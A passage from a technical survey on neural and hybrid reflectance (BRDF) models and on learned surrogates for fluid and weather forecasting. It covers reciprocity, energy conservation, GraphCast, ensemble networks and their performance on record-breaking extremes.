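where $\alpha$ is the roughness. For facets lying flat, $D$ equals $1/(\pi\alpha^2)$, so halving the roughness makes the centre of the highlight about four times brighter, and also narrower.

$F$ is the share of light that each facet reflects, named after the physicist Augustin-Jean Fresnel. Renderers usually compute it with Christophe Schlick's approximation:

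$$F=F_0+(1-F_0)(1-h\cdot\omega_i)^5,\qquad F_0=\left(\frac{\eta-1}{\eta+1}\right)^2$$

The second formula gives the fraction of light that a non-metal facet reflects when the light strikes it head-on, with $\eta$ as the refractive index. Glass with an index of 1.5 reflects 4 per cent of the light head-on and nearly all of it at a grazing angle. The same effect makes a varnished table look like a mirror when seen almost edge-on.

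$G$ is the share of the facets that other facets neither shade from the lamp nor hide from the viewer. Cook and Torrance used a version derived for V-shaped grooves:

$$G=\min\left\{1,\ \frac{2(n\cdot h)(n\cdot\omega_o)}{\omega_o\cdot h},\ \frac{2(n\cdot h)(n\cdot\omega_i)}{\omega_o\cdot h}\right\}$$

The denominator of the highlight term comes from geometry. Tilting a mirror by a small angle turns the reflected ray by twice that angle. When light hits the mirror head-on, this doubling applies in both directions of tilt, so the light from a small range of facet orientations spreads over a range of directions four times as large. The two cosines convert from the area of the facets to the area of the surface as seen from the lamp and from the viewer's position.

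| Parameter | Meaning to a physicist | Meaning to an artist |
|---|---|---|
| Diffuse albedo $k_d$ | Share of light scattered back from inside the material | Base colour |
| Refractive index $\eta$ | How strongly the boundary with air reflects | Strength of the shine, and its tint on metals |
| Roughness $\alpha$ | Spread of the facets' slopes | How sharp or blurred the highlight is |

An isotropic material needs seven numbers: three colour values for $k_d$, three for $\eta$, and one roughness. Brushed metal needs a second roughness because its highlight stretches in one direction.

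Reciprocity holds because swapping the two directions leaves $h$ unchanged and $h\cdot\omega_i$ always equals $h\cdot\omega_o$. The same kind of proof works for newer variants, and *The Minimal Retroreflective Microfacet Model* (2026) gives one for a formula describing surfaces that send light back towards its source. The simple sum above does not guarantee energy conservation. A matt term with $k_d=1$ already returns all the light, so adding any highlight exceeds the limit.

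The microfacet formula encodes a physical mechanism that people can check by measuring a surface's slopes under a microscope and comparing them with the fitted $\alpha$. But the simple version ignores wave effects, layers of varnish or paint, and light that bounces between facets, so its best fit to a real material can be visibly wrong.

### Networks fitted to measurements

The usual test data are the MERL measurements, published in 2003 by Wojciech Matusik and colleagues and named after Mitsubishi Electric Research Laboratories. They cover 100 isotropic materials, including metals, plastics, paints and fabrics. Each material's reflectance is stored as a table with $90\times90\times180$ combinations of angles in three colours, which comes to about 4.4 million values, or 34 megabytes.

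In *Neural BRDF Representation and Importance Sampling* (2021), Sztrajman, Rainer and colleagues replaced each table with a very small network. Its six inputs are the components of the halfway vector $h$ and of a difference vector $d$, which is the incoming direction expressed in a frame centred on $h$. It has two hidden layers of 21 units each, and its three outputs give the red, green and blue reflectance. A final exponential keeps the outputs positive. The network has 675 weights and occupies 2.7 kilobytes. Training took between ten seconds and three minutes, and took longest for the most mirror-like materials.

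Sztrajman and colleagues rendered images with each model and compared them with images made from the full tables.

| Model | Mean absolute error over the MERL materials |
|---|---|
| GGX formula | 0.0189 |
| Best formula tested (Löw and colleagues, 2012) | 0.0080 |
| Network, directions sampled evenly | 0.0072 |
| Network, more samples near the highlight | 0.0028 |

Most of the network's advantage over the best formula came from how its training samples were distributed. With even sampling, it was only slightly ahead on this measure and slightly behind on a measure of structural similarity between images. Highlights occupy a small part of the range of directions but largely determine how a shiny object looks, so evenly spread samples give them too little weight in the loss. Networks with about 100 weights were less accurate than the formulas, but about 300 weights were enough to beat them.

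In 2025 computer-vision researchers in Munich compared a wider range of designs. In some, a network only supplied the parameters of an existing formula at each point on an object. One of these formulas was the Disney model, also called the Principled BRDF, which Brent Burley published in 2012 with controls chosen for artists. In other designs, networks produced the reflectance themselves, either directly or as the sum of a matt part and a highlight. The researchers scored the images in decibels, a logarithmic scale on which ten more decibels mean a tenth of the squared error.

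On images rendered from MERL measurements, a single network reached 52.35 decibels and the Disney model 46.46, so the network's squared error was roughly a quarter of the Disney model's. On photographs of real objects, the best neural model reached 42.38 and the best parametric model 41.89, so the neural model's squared error was only about a tenth lower. Photographs also contain camera noise, light bouncing between parts of the object, and errors in the recorded shape and lighting. These affect every model alike, which probably explains much of why the gap is smaller. The network's large lead on rendered images is therefore weak evidence of how much better a reconstruction from photographs will look.

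### Whether networks learn the constraints

The Munich group also tested its trained models for reciprocity and energy conservation. The reciprocity test swaps the two directions and compares the outputs. The energy conservation test adds up the reflected light over all outgoing directions and checks whether the total exceeds the incoming light. The results suggest that networks do not learn these constraints from data. An ordinary loss does not enforce them, since it compares values only at the sampled pairs of directions.

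The MERL tables could hide a failure of reciprocity. As Sztrajman and colleagues explain, the tables store one angle only from 0 to 180 degrees, and users fill in the other half by assuming reciprocity. A network trained only on the stored half would never get examples of the same pair of light and view directions in both orders.

A network is guaranteed to be reciprocal, whatever its weights, if its inputs stay the same when the incoming and outgoing directions are swapped. In the frame centred on $h$, these directions are $(d_x,d_y,d_z)$ and $(-d_x,-d_y,d_z)$. Swapping them reverses the signs of $d_x$ and $d_y$, which gives an ordinary network a different input. If the network instead receives $d_x^2$, $d_y^2$, $d_xd_y$ and $d_z$, none of which changes, it must give the same output. These inputs lose only the information about which direction was incoming, which makes no difference in a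 reciprocal material. The Munich group enforced reciprocity exactly with an input mapping, and *Neural apparent BRDF fields for multiview photometric stereo* (2022) had also used angles that stay the same under the swap.

Energy conservation is harder to build in because it depends on an integral over all outgoing directions, while the network computes one direction at a time. *Neural apparent BRDF fields* left it to future work for that reason. A penalty in the loss can discourage violations but, like the penalty in a PINN, does not rule them out. Zhou and colleagues used such a penalty in their 2024 extension of Sztrajman's network. *PureSample* (2025) describes a model with a separate term for the total share of light reflected, which the renderer can keep between 0 and 1.

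Networks that do not guarantee reciprocity may still come close to it. The *PureSample* experiments did not enforce reciprocity, and swapping the directions produced no noticeable change in the images. De Oliveira, Karpova and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid Neural-Microfacet BRDF Model for Real-Time Rendering*, found errors below 0.0001 for most of their fitted materials. A matt grey surface that reflects half the light has a BRDF of about 0.16, so an error of that size would be less than 0.1%. A network that closely fits reciprocal data will be nearly reciprocal within the range of that data, but it may not be if someone changes the fitted material or uses directions that the training data did not cover.

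### Replacing parts of the formula

Hybrid models keep part of the microfacet formula and use neural networks for the rest. For decades, experts had improved reflectance formulas by finding a term that performed badly and designing a better one. In *Neural Enhancement of Analytical Appearance Models*, Shen, Ma and colleagues (2026) automated both steps, using a small network as the replacement term.

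The method splits the GGX formula into 11 parts. Six are terms: the matt reflection $\mathcal M$, the highlight's colour $\mathcal S$, the factors $\mathcal D$, $\mathcal F$ and $\mathcal G$, and a normalising factor $1/\mathcal E$. The other five are the additions and multiplications that join them. The method can keep each part or replace it with a network, which gives $2^{11}=2{,}048$ possible models, too many to train. The search therefore starts with the original formula and, at each step, trains the current model and the 11 models that differ from it in one part. After 30 passes through the data, it keeps the most accurate of these 12, and it repeats this until no single change helps. It can also restore an original part that it replaced earlier. The result may not be the best of the 2,048, since two changes might help together when neither helps alone.

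The search replaced the normalising factor first, then $\mathcal G$, then the multiplication joining $\mathcal F$ and $\mathcal G$, and finally $\mathcal F$. With hats marking the networks, the final model is

$$f_r=\mathcal M+\mathcal S\cdot\mathcal D\cdot\big(\hat{\mathcal F}\,\hat{\times}\,\hat{\mathcal G}\big)\cdot\widehat{(1/\mathcal E)}$$

Shen and colleagues point out that researchers had improved the same terms by hand. But the parts the search replaced may not be the physically wrong ones. The normalising factor is the most secure part of the derivation, because it is only geometry. The factors multiply one another and the measurements give only their product, so a network in one place can correct an error that arose in another. When Shen and colleagues changed the number of passes between steps, the search replaced a different multiplication, and the final model was otherwise the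 same.

The original formula has 12 parameters in this version, including the surface's orientation, colours and roughness. The enhanced model has 39, because each material also gets 27 new numbers that the networks take as inputs. The networks' roughly 7,000 weights are the same for every material, so the user fits a new material by adjusting only the 39 parameters.

Shen and colleagues trained the model on more than 28 million samples from several collections and tested it on materials absent from the training data, including 62 from the Swiss university EPFL. The model matched these materials much better than the plain GGX formula did. Its accuracy was comparable to that of Sztrajman's approach, which trains a separate network for every material. It was more accurate than Sztrajman's approach on brushed and other anisotropic materials when both used the same number of measurements, presumably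 because the formula supplied some information missing from the measurements.

Two further comparisons tested whether the formula's structure helped. In one, Shen and colleagues kept the whole formula and added a network at the end to correct its output. This was less accurate than the enhanced model, whether the correcting network was of similar size or five times larger. In the other, they replaced all 11 parts with networks, and this larger model was also less accurate. So the retained terms improved the fit and made part of the model readable. However, the enhanced model failed on a colour-changing paint that neither the formula nor the training data covered.

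The 27 added parameters have no known meaning. Shen and colleagues demonstrate editing only with the two albedos, such as changing the base colour or making the highlight four times stronger. The other original parameters are also harder to interpret than before. Roughness still controls $\mathcal D$ in the familiar way, but the networks that replaced $\mathcal F$ and $\mathcal G$ receive all 12 original parameters, so changing the roughness has a second effect that nobody can read from the formula.

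### Keeping the old parameters meaningful

De Oliveira and colleagues, most of them at the games company Ubisoft, addressed this problem through the loss function. Their model leaves the microfacet formula $f_a$ whole and lets one network adjust its output:

$$f=f_c+f_g\times f_a$$

The gate $f_g$, between 0 and 1, can dim the formula's result in some directions, and the positive correction $f_c$ can add light in others. Each material has its own physical parameters and a short latent code of four or eight numbers, which are learned in training and are not in the data. The code identifies which material the shared network is correcting.

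The loss combines the error of the complete model with the error of $f_a$ alone. The second part makes the formula fit the material as closely as it can, which leaves less for the network to correct. When de Oliveira and colleagues removed the second part, the formula fit the material less closely, the network made up the difference, and the roughness and colour no longer matched what a viewer saw. Minimizing the complete model's error alone could not have prevented this, because many combinations of formula and correction add up to the same reflectance.

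On the MERL materials, a version of the hybrid with three hidden layers of 32 units had an average image error of 0.0051, compared with 0.0099 for GGX alone. A purely neural model with the same number of values per material, based on the design in *Real-Time Neural Appearance Models* (2023), had an error of 0.0062. The hybrid's advantage shrank as the networks grew, and on another set of materials the largest purely neural model was slightly better. This suggests that the GGX formula mainly saves network capacity, since a large enough network can learn the broad shape of a highlight without it.

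With only an additive correction, the error measured directly on the BRDF was about twice as large as with the gate and correction together. This agrees with Shen's finding about networks added at the end. A highlight can be thousands of times brighter than its surroundings, so a small error in its width requires a huge added correction in some directions and almost none in others.

An artist can change the roughness, colour or refractive index of a fitted material, keep the network's correction, and get a plausible result. De Oliveira and colleagues caution that large changes may not work, because training did not force the code to be independent of the physical parameters. The model also handles iridescent materials poorly, because they do not look like a single smooth highlight.

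Disney's researchers took another route. Sharma, Portenier and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Material Adapter*, let a network choose the parameters of the Principled BRDF and left all the computation of reflected light to the formula. With one fixed set of parameters, the formula could not reproduce layered materials such as metal under a tinted varnish, whose colour shifts as the viewer moves. Sharma and colleagues therefore blended two copies of the formula and let the network reset both sets of parameters, and the blend, for each incoming direction:

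$$f_r(\omega_i,\omega_o)=a(\omega_i)\,f_{\text{base}}\big(\omega_i,\omega_o;p_1(\omega_i)\big)+\big(1-a(\omega_i)\big)\,f_{\text{base}}\big(\omega_i,\omega_o;p_2(\omega_i)\big)$$

This design preserves energy conservation but breaks reciprocity. The energy limit applies to each incoming direction separately. For any one direction, the model is a weighted average of two formulas that obey the limit, so it does too. Reciprocity involves two different incoming directions, for which the network may produce unrelated parameters. Sharma and colleagues accept this because film renderers that trace light in only one direction rarely need exact reciprocity.

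The adapter is a surrogate for a simulator that follows random light paths through the layers of a material. Sharma and colleagues trained it on 8,000 layered materials from the simulator. On materials outside the training set, it rendered images in 5.75 seconds on average, compared with 9.90 for the simulator. Artists still work with the simulator's own inputs, such as the roughness of the varnish or the density of the tint, so they have meaningful controls without needing to understand the network. The parameters that the network passes to the formula also have familiar names, but these are mainly a convenient way to describe the shape of a highlight, because a "roughness" that changes with the angle of the light is no longer a property of the surface.

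### What latent codes allow

In a purely neural model, the only controls are the latent code and the weights. Sztrajman and colleagues trained a second network to compress the 675 weights of each material's network into a latent code of 32 numbers and expand them again. Materials with similar colour or shininess had similar codes. Interpolating linearly between two materials' codes produced a smooth series of believable materials. Averaging the 675 weights directly produced a series in which the highlights did not change smoothly. Two networks can compute similar functions with their units in different roles, so averaging their weights can mix unrelated quantities.

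Compression raised the average error from 0.0028 to 0.0178, close to that of the GGX formula, though each code has more than four times as many numbers as GGX has parameters. Sztrajman and colleagues suggest using the original networks wherever quality matters and the codes for exploring materials.

Latent codes are good for blending, so an artist can immediately get a material halfway between two samples. But the directions in the latent space are unlabelled, so an artist who wants the same material with a sharper highlight has to find out which combination of numbers produces that and whether it changes anything else. De Oliveira and colleagues say that their codes are not interpretable, and that editing one by hand may produce something that no longer behaves like a BRDF.

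### Searching for a better formula

In 2014, a decade before these hybrids, *genBRDF*, by Brady, Lawrence and colleagues, used genetic programming, a form of symbolic regression, to search for a better formula. The search started from the Cook–Torrance model. In each generation it altered formulas at random, exchanged pieces between them and favoured those that best fitted eight MERL materials. One run tried about 400,000 formulas and took 30 to 60 hours on a cluster of 24 graphics processors.

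Longer formulas usually fit better, so Brady and colleagues kept only those that no other formula beat on both accuracy and length. Three experiments left about 120 candidates, which they then examined by hand. They singled out one, Model A:

$$f_r=\frac{k_d}{\pi}+k_s\,\frac{D'F}{4\,(\omega_i\cdot h)},\qquad D'=e^{-\left(\tan\delta/\beta^2\right)^{a}}$$

Here $k_s$ is the strength of the highlight and $\delta$ is the angle between $h$ and the surface normal. In the distribution that Cook and Torrance used, the exponent corresponding to $a$ is always 2. Letting it vary allows highlights with a sharp peak and a wide glow, which many of the measured materials have. Model A gave the most accurate image for 20 of the 40 test materials, and the next best formula did so for 10. A reader can also see that Model A is reciprocal, since $\omega_i\cdot h=\omega_o\cdot h$.

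The search did not reliably produce reciprocal formulas, so Brady and colleagues had to test each one numerically and discard those that failed. They also tried forcing reciprocity by averaging every formula with a version that swapped the light and view directions, but the search then found nothing useful.

Model A had an advantage over older formulas but not over networks. Shen and colleagues' enhanced model was more accurate than another *genBRDF* formula on most materials. They also improved that formula by using their method to replace some of its terms with networks.

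A formula found by a search can also be hard to understand. One of the *genBRDF* formulas for metals contains the constant $\cos^4(1°)$, or 0.9994, a leftover that could probably be replaced by 1. *An analytic BRDF for materials with spherical Lambertian scatterers* (2021) uses symbolic regression to produce a fast approximation that includes the numbers 0.0151829 and 0.249978 and raises the albedo to the power 1.85432. The formula fits on one line, but a reader can learn little about light from its constants. Model A is much clearer, but Brady and colleagues could not derive its simplified geometry term from first principles, and they warn against physically interpreting terms found by a search.

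## Learned surrogates for fluids and weather

Unlike a reflectance network, which computes each answer directly from its inputs, a surrogate for moving air or water usually predicts one short step and then starts the next from its own prediction, so its errors can build up. Weather forecasting is the best-tested case because forecasters can compare every prediction with the weather that followed, and the networks compete with physical models developed over decades.

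### One forecast step in GraphCast

*GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) describes the atmosphere by its values at 1,038,240 points, spaced a quarter of a degree apart in latitude and longitude. The network predicts 227 numbers at each point, so one state of the weather contains about 236 million values. Five of the 227 describe the surface, including rainfall and the temperature two metres above the ground. The other 222 are the temperature, humidity, three components of wind and height of the pressure surface at each of 37 pressure levels. GraphCast takes the present state and the one from six hours earlier, and predicts the state six hours ahead. The earlier state helps because a recorded state is an incomplete description of the atmosphere. Adding a third state improved the predictions too little to justify the extra memory.

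The first stage, the encoder, moves the data from this grid, whose points are closer together near the poles, to a mesh of 40,962 nodes spread almost evenly over the globe. Lam and colleagues built the mesh from an icosahedron, a solid with 20 triangular faces. They split each triangle into four and pushed the new corners out to the sphere, and did this six times. They kept the links from every stage, so the longest are about 7,000 kilometres and the shortest about 110. Small networks turn the values at each grid point into 512 latent variables, and each mesh node combines the variables from the grid points around it.

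The second stage, the processor, passes information between the nodes in 16 rounds. Let $v_r$ be the list of numbers at node $r$, and $e_{sr}$ the list attached to the link from node $s$ to node $r$, which starts out describing only the link's length and direction. Each round computes

$$e'_{sr}=\phi_e\big(e_{sr},\,v_s,\,v_r\big),\qquad v'_r=\phi_v\Big(v_r,\ \sum_{s}e'_{sr}\Big)$$

and then adds $e'$ and $v'$ to the old values. The first formula computes a "message" from the link and the nodes at its two ends. The second adds up all the messages reaching node $r$ and uses the total to work out how that node should change. Both $\phi_e$ and $\phi_v$ are small networks with one hidden layer. Each round has its own pair, which applies everywhere on Earth.

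A simulator also updates each grid point from its neighbours, and Lam and colleagues compare networks of this kind to learned solvers. But the long links make a difference, because 16 rounds over the shortest links alone could carry information only about 1,800 kilometres, while fast pressure waves in the atmosphere cross more than 6,000 kilometres in six hours.

In the last stage, the decoder, each grid point receives the results from the three mesh nodes at the corners of the triangle around it. A final network turns these into 227 changes for that point, which GraphCast adds to the present state. GraphCast therefore learns corrections to a forecast of no change.

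Lam and colleagues trained the network's 36.7 million weights on the years 1979 to 2017 of ERA5, a reanalysis from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). This took about four weeks on 32 of Google's TPU chips. The loss is the average, over grid points $i$, variables $j$ and forecast steps, of

$$s_j\,w_j\,a_i\,\big(\hat x_{ij}-x_{ij}\big)^2$$

where $\hat x_{ij}$ is the prediction and $x_{ij}$ the ERA5 value. The factor $a_i$ is the area that the grid point represents, $s_j$ puts variables with large and small typical changes on the same scale, and $w_j$ gives more weight to the dense air near the ground. No equation of motion appears in the loss or the architecture, although MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, found internal patterns that track cyclones and sea ice. Most AI weather models share the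 sequence of encoder, processor and decoder, according to Tempest, Bevlich and Craig (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models*. They add that training lets a network use any helpful relation in the data, including ones that nobody has discovered.

### Fourier layers and attention

Designers can also connect distant places without a mesh. The Fourier neural operator, which Li, Kovachki and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Fourier Neural Operator for Parametric Partial Differential Equations*, rewrites a flow as a sum of waves of different lengths. If $v(x)$ is the list of latent variables at position $x$, one layer computes

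$$v_{\text{new}}(x)=\sigma\Big(W\,v(x)+\mathcal F^{-1}\big[R\cdot\mathcal F v\big](x)\Big)$$

The Fourier transform $\mathcal F$ finds the strength of each wave, the learned matrices $R$ rescale and mix these strengths, and $\mathcal F^{-1}$ turns the waves back into a field. The layer keeps only the longest waves, typically 12 in each direction. The matrix $W$ acts on each point separately, and the nonlinear function $\sigma$ creates some shorter waves again.

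Each wave extends over the whole region, so a single layer links all locations. An ordinary image-processing network would need many layers to do this, as *Physics-Informed Neural Networks and Neural Operators for Parametric PDEs* (2025) explains. With the fast Fourier transform, the computation for $N$ grid points grows as $N\log N$ instead of $N^2$, but the points must lie on a regular grid. The learned matrices apply to waves rather than grid points, so a network trained on a 64 by 64 grid also runs on a 256 by 256 grid. On two-dimensional flows, the error was below 1 per cent at a viscosity of 0.001 and 8 per cent at 0.0001, where the flow is more turbulent. *FourCastNet* (2022) applied a variant of the method to global weather.

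Walrus, a network from the research group Polymathic AI, is a transformer with 1.3 billion weights. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026), in *Sparse Probes and Murky Physics*, describe how it works on a two-dimensional flow. An encoder adjusts how much it shrinks each snapshot so that any resolution yields a 32 by 32 grid of patches. The patches then pass through 40 blocks. In each block, one layer exchanges information between places and another between a snapshot and the earlier ones. Both layers use attention, in which the network computes from the data how much each item should contribute to another, whereas GraphCast's links are fixed in advance. Attention requires much more computation on large grids. Comparing every pair takes about a million comparisons for Walrus's 1,024 patches but would take about a trillion for GraphCast's grid points, so Lam and colleagues chose a mesh instead.

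Polymathic AI trained Walrus, a foundation model, on 19 kinds of physical system, from plasma to sound waves. Most came from The Well, a 15-terabyte collection of simulations. Because Walrus learned from simulators, it could not improve on the physical models behind its data, unlike GraphCast. Even its single-step predictions have too much energy at small scales, though they look right to the eye.

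### Rollouts and blurring

GraphCast makes a ten-day forecast by a rollout of 40 steps. If $G$ is the network and a hat marks a prediction, the first three are

$$\hat X^{1}=G(X^{0},X^{-1}),\qquad \hat X^{2}=G(\hat X^{1},X^{0}),\qquad \hat X^{3}=G(\hat X^{2},\hat X^{1})$$

From the third step on, the network receives only its own predictions. A simple model shows how the errors build up. Suppose that each step adds a new error $\delta$ and multiplies the existing error by $A$. After $n$ steps the total is

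$$\varepsilon_n=\delta\,\frac{A^n-1}{A-1}$$

The error after 40 steps is about $40\,\delta$ when $A$ is very close to 1 and about $440\,\delta$ when $A=1.1$. In the atmosphere, $A$ exceeds 1 because the weather is chaotic, so small differences grow even in a perfect model. A network's predicted states also differ slightly from any real weather, and after enough steps they can leave the training distribution, where the network's one-step error is larger.

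One remedy is to train on rollouts. Lam and colleagues first trained GraphCast on single steps, then raised the number gradually to 12, which covers three days. Long forecasts became more accurate, but also smoother. The smoothing comes from the squared-error loss, which favours the average of the possible outcomes, as in the square-root exercise. If $x$ is the present state and $y$ the future one, the average $\mathbb E[y\mid x]$ varies less than the weather does:

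$$\operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb E[y\mid x]\big)=\operatorname{Var}(y)-\mathbb E\big[\operatorname{Var}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The last term is the uncertainty that remains when the present state is known. It grows as the forecast gets longer, starting with small features such as individual storms, so these fade first. If a cyclone could be in either of two places in five days, the average of the two outcomes has two weak cyclones.

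Newer weather networks avoid this by producing an ensemble, a set of forecasts that each show one possible future. GenCast, also from Google DeepMind, starts from random noise and refines it into a plausible weather state. FGN, a later Google DeepMind network, makes random changes inside the network itself. Its training minimises the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

$$\text{CRPS}=\mathbb E\,\lvert X-y\rvert-\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\,\lvert X-X'\rvert$$

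Here $X$ and $X'$ are two independent forecasts from the network and $y$ is what happened. The first term rewards forecasts that are close to the truth, and the second rewards forecasts that differ from one another. Fifty copies of the same smooth average therefore score worse, on average, than fifty forecasts that reflect the real uncertainty.

### Accuracy of current weather networks

Lam and colleagues compared GraphCast with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physical forecast and the leading single forecast at the time. GraphCast had the lower error on 90.3 per cent of 1,380 combinations of variable, height and lead time, scored over the year 2018. HRES did better mostly in the stratosphere, which has very little weight in GraphCast's training loss. Squared error favours smooth forecasts, so Lam and colleagues also blurred each system's forecasts by the amount that most reduced their error.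 GraphCast was still better on 88.0 per cent of the combinations. It produced a ten-day forecast in less than a minute on one TPU chip, while HRES took about an hour on a cluster with 11,664 processor cores, though HRES used a finer grid.

*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested the newer ensemble networks on 178 tropical cyclones of at least hurricane strength. For the 53 storms of 2025, it compared FGN and GenCast with ECMWF's physical ensemble. A tracking program searched each forecast for the storm. For 41 of the storms, the program found enough tracks from every system to estimate the probability each ensemble had assigned to the storm's observed position.

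| Forecast system | Forecasts in which the program found the storm | Mean score for position (lower is better) | Share of storms on which it scored best |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGN | 78.9% | 12.13 | 59% |
| GenCast | 78.0% | 12.55 | 34% |
| ECMWF's physical ensemble | 66.2% | 13.06 | 7% |

The score is the negative logarithm of the probability density, so a difference of 0.93 means FGN typically placed about two and a half times as much probability at the right spot as the physical ensemble. FGN beat the physical ensemble on about 90 per cent of the storms. The advantage was smaller in an earlier test on the storms of 2021 to 2023, with networks trained only on ERA5. GenCast beat the physical ensemble on 68 per cent of those storms and Nvidia's FourCastNet 3 on 58 per cent.

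The networks improved forecasts of where a storm's strong winds would be, but did not improve forecasts of their speed to the same degree. In 2025, both FGN and GenCast predicted peak winds that were too weak for much of the forecast, while the physical ensemble stayed within 10 per cent of the reference.

### Speed compared with conventional solvers

Outside weather, the main argument for surrogates has been speed. On a grid of 256 by 256 points, the Fourier operator of Li and colleagues took 0.005 seconds, while a conventional solver took 2.2 seconds. A conventional solver can also run faster on a coarser grid, but loses some accuracy. Comparing a very accurate solver with a less accurate network therefore exaggerates the network's speed advantage.

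McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, checked how common such comparisons were. Their two rules for a fair comparison were that the methods must have equal accuracy or equal running time, and that the conventional solver must be an efficient one for the equation. They found 82 papers up to April 2023 that compared the speed of a learned solver with a conventional one on equations from fluid mechanics, and 76 reported that the learned solver was better. They judged that 60 of the 76 broke at least one rule, 2 might have, and 14 made a fair comparison. Those 14 papers tended to report smaller gains.

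They then repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger solvers. In seven cases the conventional solver beat the network. Some of the changes were very large:

| Problem | Published result for the learned method | Result against a stronger solver |
|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional flow, Fourier operator | 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| Two-dimensional flow, coarse solver with a learned part | 80 times faster | Slightly slower |
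| Substance carried along by a steady flow | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Burgers' equation, a one-dimensional model of a fluid | 1,000 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Poisson's equation, used to find the pressure | 12 times faster | 35 to 500 times slower |

The stronger solver compared with the Fourier operator used a grid of only 7 by 7 cells, with a curved surface fitted inside each cell. A grid that coarse can match the network's accuracy only if the test flow contains little fine detail. The network was faster on this problem, but the problem was much easier than the original comparison suggested.

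These times also leave out the cost of making the surrogate. If running the simulator takes $t_s$, running the surrogate takes $t_n$, and producing the data and training take $T$, the surrogate saves time only after

$$N>\frac{T}{t_s-t_n}$$

uses. A surrogate that needed 1,000 simulator runs for its training data cannot pay off until someone has asked it for more than 1,000 answers. An engineer who is searching through thousands of wing shapes may well reach that number, but one who wants to check a single design will not.

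McGreivy and Hakim also found signs that researchers seldom publish failures. They compared the 76 papers with a random sample of 60 papers on PINNs, which are usually slower than conventional solvers when the equation and starting conditions are known. Of the 76 papers, 80 per cent mentioned relative speed or computing requirements in the abstract, compared with 8 per cent of the PINN papers.

The counts cover research up to early 2023 but not every kind of flow. McGreivy and Hakim left out weather, as well as Reynolds-averaged and large-eddy simulations, which engineers use for most flows around vehicles. Following their first rule, a buyer of such a surrogate can still usefully ask how fast the existing solver would run if it had to be only as accurate as the surrogate. GraphCast passes this test much more easily than the early flow surrogates did. It was faster than HRES, a leading operational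 system, and more accurate on most measures, so running HRES on a coarser grid would not have closed the gap.

### Storms stronger than any in the training data

A good average score can hide poor forecasts of rare events, which matter most for public safety. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested this by removing strong storms from the training data. A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but absent from the historical record. They trained FourCastNet on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015 in five versions:

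- the complete data;
- the data without any moment when the pressure somewhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals, which removes storms of roughly Category 3 to 5;
- a set of the same size as the second, with moments removed at random but all strong storms kept;
- the data without strong storms in the western Pacific;
- the data without strong storms in the North Atlantic.

The researchers trained each version five times, starting from different random weights. They tested the resulting 25 networks on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, all of which had central pressures that fell below 970 hectopascals.

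The networks trained without strong storms could not predict them, and their forecasts barely went below 980 hectopascals. When a forecast began after the storm's pressure had already fallen below the 988-hectopascal threshold, they predicted that the storm would weaken, back towards the pressures in their training data. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, all their forecasts showed the storm weakening at first and staying above 980 hectopascals for five days. Warnings based on them would have described a much less dangerous storm. The networks trained on randomly reduced data did about as well as those trained on the full data, so the smaller amount of data did not cause the failure.

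All versions forecast everyday weather equally well, and the networks trained without strong storms predicted the tracks of Category 5 storms about as well as the others, so the problem did not show up in global scores or predicted tracks. Large-scale winds steer cyclones, and these winds are seldom unusual. Rare tracks are harder to predict. Pangu-Weather, a weather transformer from Huawei, beat physical models on typhoon tracks overall between 2020 and 2024 but did worse than they did on sudden turns such as Typhoon Khanun's in 2023, according to *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025).

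The networks could transfer what they had learned between oceans. Those trained without strong Pacific storms but with strong Atlantic ones predicted pressures well below 970 hectopascals for many Pacific storms. On 3 of the 13 Pacific storms, they did about as well as the networks trained on complete data. Training on storms outside the tropics did not help, even though their pressure often falls below 988 hectopascals. Those storms draw their energy from temperature contrasts between air masses, while tropical cyclones draw theirs from heat released by condensing water, and wind and pressure are related differently in the two. FourCastNet therefore did more than memorize past storms at particular places, but it did not learn how a moderate tropical storm becomes an extreme one.

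### Record heat, cold and wind

Sun and colleagues removed the extremes on purpose, whereas Zhang, Fischer and colleagues looked for real events that exceeded anything in the training data in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026). For every grid point and calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperature and the strongest wind in ERA5 between 1979 and 2017. Values in 2020 broke the heat records 162,751 times, the cold records 32,991 times and the wind records 53,345 times. One heatwave can account for many of these because it breaks records at neighbouring points and at several times of day.

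Across all weather in 2020, GraphCast and the Chinese network Fuxi predicted temperature better than HRES at most lead times. GraphCast, Fuxi and Pangu-Weather all predicted wind better than HRES at nearly all lead times. For record-breaking weather, however, HRES was better than all three at almost every lead time. The networks underestimated both record heat and record cold, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. A forecast with an upper limit shows the same pattern. If a network never predicts above 40 degrees, its error is at least 1 degree when the temperature reaches 41 and at least 4 when it reaches 44.

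Choosing test cases by the observed weather can favour a system that predicts extremes too often, because the test leaves out its false alarms. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a second test on cases where the forecast exceeded the record, and HRES was again better. It was also better in both 2018 and 2020, and it beat versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather tuned for daily use when all were scored against the same reference data.

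The averaging loss probably explains some of the shortfall, because when a record is only one of several possible outcomes, their average falls short of it. But the gap between HRES and the networks was widest for forecasts of a few days or less, when there is the least uncertainty to average over. Sun's experiment points more directly to missing data, because all 25 networks had the same loss and only those trained without strong tropical storms failed on them completely.

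Zhang and colleagues tested networks that produce a single forecast, and Physics World reports that they are now testing ensembles. Chalumeau and colleagues' results for ensemble networks are encouraging, because the networks' advantage in CRPS over the physical ensemble was larger around cyclones than over the globe as a whole. The two studies do not contradict each other, since most hurricane-strength storms resemble some storm in the training data, while record-breaking ones do not.

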